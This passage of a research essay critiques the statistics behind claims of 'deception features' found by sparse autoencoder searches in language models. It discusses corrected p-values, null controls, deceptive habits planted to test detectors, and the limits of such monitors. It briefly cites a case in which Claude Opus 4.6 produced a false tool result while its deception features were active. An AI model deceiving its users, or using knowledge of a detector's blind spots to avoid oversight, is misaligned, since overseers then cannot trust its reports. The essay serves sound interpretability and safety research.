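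We can't calculate a corrected p-value for any of the 90 Claude 3 Sonnet features, because the study doesn't report how many prompts were behind each feature or how often each one fires on ordinary text. With three prompts per feature, the expected number of chance matches in the largest dictionary might be 0.02 or 120, depending on how unevenly its features fire.

Templeton and colleagues tested four features more thoroughly. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each, and when a feature activated strongly, the text almost always fitted its label. But the researchers had chosen these four for their simple meanings, and none was a safety feature. They found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its subject is present.

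The best-tested safety feature in "Scaling Monosemanticity" responds to errors in computer code. The researchers found it on a misspelled Python variable, then showed that it also fires on similar bugs in two other languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning the feature up made the model report an error in correct code. Turning it far down made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These tests did not include random features for comparison, but general damage to the model is unlikely to produce opposite effects that both fit the label. The paper describes no comparable set of near-miss tests for the deception features. An equivalent test would check whether the secrecy feature stays inactive on text about privacy, surprise parties and anonymous gifts, and it already fires on a remark about pseudonymous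 giving.

Anthropic compared the features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card with ten random ones, which makes this work better controlled than most. However, judged by rank alone, a feature with a larger effect than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or 9%. No single feature could therefore pass at 5%, even before correcting for the 14 directions that Anthropic suppressed. A feature with a larger effect than 300 random ones would pass after that correction, since 14/301 is 4.7%.

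In the published case of the false tool result, Claude Opus 4.6's deception features were active, although Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive. This counts against using the features to detect intent. But one case can't give a false-alarm rate, so the features stay in the group that we can't judge.

**The 112 steering features.** Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information at a user's explicit request. A feature that helps a model keep information confidential when asked meets that definition, but it is little evidence of whether the model would lie on its own initiative. The statistical evidence is also weak. In a rank-based test, the p-value for the two most connected features can't be below 3.4%, and correcting for the two directions of steering raises that minimum to 6.9%. A new experiment could still show that some of the 112 have a specific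 effect on secrecy.

### How the verdict changes with the scope of the search

A corrected p-value depends on how many places we count as searched. The concealment features are the only case with enough published p-values to show this. The researcher searched one dictionary for layer 50 of a Llama model with 80 layers. The table gives the Bonferroni-corrected p-values for that search, for three dictionaries of the same size, and for one such dictionary at every layer. The last column shows how many 80-layer searches, each with a different set of prompts, a researcher could run before the corrected p-value passed 5%.

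| Feature | Local p-value | One dictionary | Three dictionaries | Every layer | Searches of every layer before 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725, stock phrases about being an AI | 5.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²³ | More than 10²¹ |
| 53054, praise for the question | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% | 0.014% | 0.4% | 13 |
| 33404, difference only after training | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.35% | 1.1% | 28% | None |
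| 15266, not described | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6% | 7.8% | 100% | None |

The feature that survives under any reasonable scope for the search responds to stock phrases. Feature 33404, whose difference appears only after training, does not survive if we count every layer as part of the search.

Feature 15266 is so close to the threshold that one discarded analysis could change whether it survives. The researcher also averaged over the whole conversation and found nothing. If that was an earlier attempt at the same search, it doubles the number of tests and raises the feature's corrected p-value from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the researcher planned it as a control from the start, the p-value stays at 2.6%.

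A layer belongs in the correction if the researcher looked at it and would have reported a match there. A company that searched all 80 layers therefore has to correct for all of them, even if it publishes only one dictionary. Someone who only ever had that dictionary doesn't have to correct for the other 79 layers. Grosso and colleagues use similar reasoning for the search for the Higgs boson. Earlier experiments had excluded low masses at 95% confidence, so physicists could have left those masses out and reduced the trials factor. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include them, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a strong signal there as a discovery.

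Checking repeatedly as data accumulate also raises the chance of a false discovery. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect, because an excess can appear at any time. A company that checks deception features at every stage of training has the same problem, so it should correct for the number of stages as well as the number of features.

Widening a search need not require many more passages if researchers plan for it. Searching all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries instead of only the largest raises the number of live features from 11.7 million to 15.5 million. In either case, if a feature must separate the two groups perfectly, 16 deceptive and 16 honest passages are enough to keep the chance of a false discovery below 5%. Allowing for 100 different sets of passages raises the requirement to only 19 of each kind. For the published Claude features, however, nobody outside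 Anthropic knows how many sets to allow for.

### Does an existence claim need a correction?

Templeton and colleagues mainly claimed that safety-relevant features exist, and that claim may not need a correction for the number of features searched. If someone searches a city of 12 million people for anyone taller than 2.2 metres and finds one, anyone can confirm the person's height with a tape measure, however many people were searched. Similarly, if a feature's 20 strongest passages all concern biological weapons, a reader can look at them and agree that such a feature exists.

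This is a good defence of a modest claim. Correction is needed when the measurement partly reflects luck, as with a match to a few prompts, or when the claim goes beyond the passages that people have checked. The label "deception feature" usually goes beyond those passages, because it suggests that the feature responds to deception in general, and perhaps that the model uses it to deceive.

Even the modest claim mostly concerns strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues were less concerned about weak activations, reasoning that the largest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. Even if that is true, a monitor would either raise many false alarms by flagging weak activations or ignore most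 of the occasions on which the feature fires.

The most practical way to check a reported feature is to test it again on new examples. If it is the only feature tested, the new result needs no correction for the original search through 12 million features.

### What a fitting label is worth

A feature that separates lies from honest answers and already has the label "people misleading others" is surely a better candidate than one labelled "semicolons". The lottery comparison doesn't account for this, because it treats every feature as equally likely to be the right one. Similarly, in physics, Grosso and colleagues note that nobody formally corrects for all the searches at a laboratory, partly because each search has a specific motivation and isn't a random scan.

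The objection is right, and a correction can take labels into account. Bonferroni works as long as the thresholds for all the features add up to 5%, so they don't have to be equal. Suppose 1,600 of 12 million live features have labels that mention deception. A researcher could give half of the 5% to those features and half to the rest. Each labelled feature then needs a p-value below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4.2 sigma, instead of 5.8. A labelled feature that matched perfectly would pass with ten passages of each kind, while the other features would still need 16.

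The researcher has to decide which labels count before seeing any results, because almost any label can seem relevant afterwards. "Empathy" and "expressing an opinion" are in Anthropic's deception category, and a researcher could argue for "semicolons" if evasive answers happened to have long sentences.

Labels help much less with confounds. If all the lies in a search involve secrets, a feature labelled "secrecy" will match them because of the secrets, and its label will make the match more convincing. Many of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested had the same problem, because they responded to stock phrases.

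Enkhbayar points out that label scores measure the quality of a description and can't distinguish a genuine feature from a spurious one. A label also can't show what steering will do, because it is based on activations, and Guo and colleagues proved that activations don't determine the effects of steering. A good label is a reason to test a feature sooner and to accept slightly weaker evidence that its match isn't luck, but it can't replace a matched intervention or a test on lies that lack the usual vocabulary.

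### The cost of missing something

Strict thresholds will reject some real deception features. If a dangerous model is deployed because researchers missed one, that could do far more harm than wasting their time on false leads.

This argument is correct for deciding what to investigate. Suppose a search returns one real deception feature and 65 chance matches, and nobody can tell them apart. Testing all 66 is worthwhile if missing the real one would be worse than spending the effort on 66 tests, which seems very likely for serious deception. A safety team should therefore use a lenient threshold for its shortlist, label it as a shortlist, and state that most of the features on it are probably chance matches.

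The argument doesn't justify using the same threshold for the final claim. A team that retrains a model to suppress a feature that matched deception only by chance has done nothing about deception and may believe it has solved the problem. People also stop checking alarms that are nearly always wrong.

With more examples, researchers can reject more chance matches without missing more real features. Suppose a real feature's activation differs between lies and honest answers by one standard deviation on average, and the scores follow normal distributions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need about 30 examples of each kind at a three-sigma threshold and about 90 at 5.8 sigma. Tripling the number of examples therefore lets them use the stricter threshold, which reduces the expected number of chance matches in a 12-million-feature dictionary from 16,000 to 0.05, while keeping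 the same chance of detecting the feature.

Using a lenient threshold also won't reveal a feature that the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. Much rarer concepts, which may include some kinds of deception that matter for safety, will usually have no feature of their own. To find those, researchers would need a larger dictionary, more examples in its training text, or a different method.

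### The smallest report a reader could judge

Six pieces of information would let a reader judge a future claim. None of the cases above comes with all six.

| What researchers should publish | What a reader can learn from it | Cases that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Live features searched, across all dictionaries and layers | How strict the threshold should be | Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI, concealment |
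| Prompt sets tried, including discarded ones | How far to widen the correction | Concealment, which mentions one alternative |
| The selection rule | Whether someone else could repeat the search | OpenAI, concealment |
| Matches in a null control, and the number of controls | How many matches are probably false | Concealment, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Planted concepts found, out of the number planted | What it means if the search finds nothing | None |
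| Results on fresh examples | How much the original score owed to luck | OpenAI |

The number of null controls matters as much as whether the test rejects them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ran its association test on 16 meaningless features, such as random directions, and the test rejected all of them. With so few controls, the true acceptance rate for meaningless features could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), which would be about 2 million features in a dictionary of 12 million. The paper also warns that some of its controls were easy to reject.

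The same paper gives an example from physics of what can go wrong without such a check. Scientists often judge a simplified model of a complicated system by whether it can predict its own future states. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, because its prediction is always zero. It passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contained no information about any of them.

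Planted concepts, such as deceptive habits that researchers deliberately train into a model, show whether a search misses real features. Null controls can't show this, because a search that rejects every feature passes all of them. If a search misses most of the planted habits, its failure to find deception in a new model is very weak evidence that the model has none.

Fresh examples should come from someone other than the person who ran the search. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents look for features using test texts they wrote themselves, then scored their choices on texts they had not seen. The unseen texts exposed faults that the agents' own tests had missed. One agent's feature didn't fire on several texts about its concept. Another agent's feature was almost perfectly selective but so weak that it scored 4 for its rank among competing features, compared with 100 for the expert's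 choice. Success depended more on how well an agent designed counterexamples than on how many features it examined.

A complete report could be short. Suppose a team searches 12 million live features for any that perfectly separate 20 lies from 20 honest answers. It tries three such sets of answers, finds two features with one set, and discards the other two sets because they yield none. The expected number of chance matches across all three sets is at most 0.0003, and the team finds none in 1,000 searches with shuffled labels. The same method finds 7 of 10 planted habits, so its true success rate is probably between 35% and 93%. On 200 new pairs written by another team, one feature is more active on the lie in 88% of pairs and the other in 54%. A reader could tell that neither match was likely to be luck, that only the first feature is promising as a lie detector, and that the team hasn't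 yet tested whether either feature affects what the model does.
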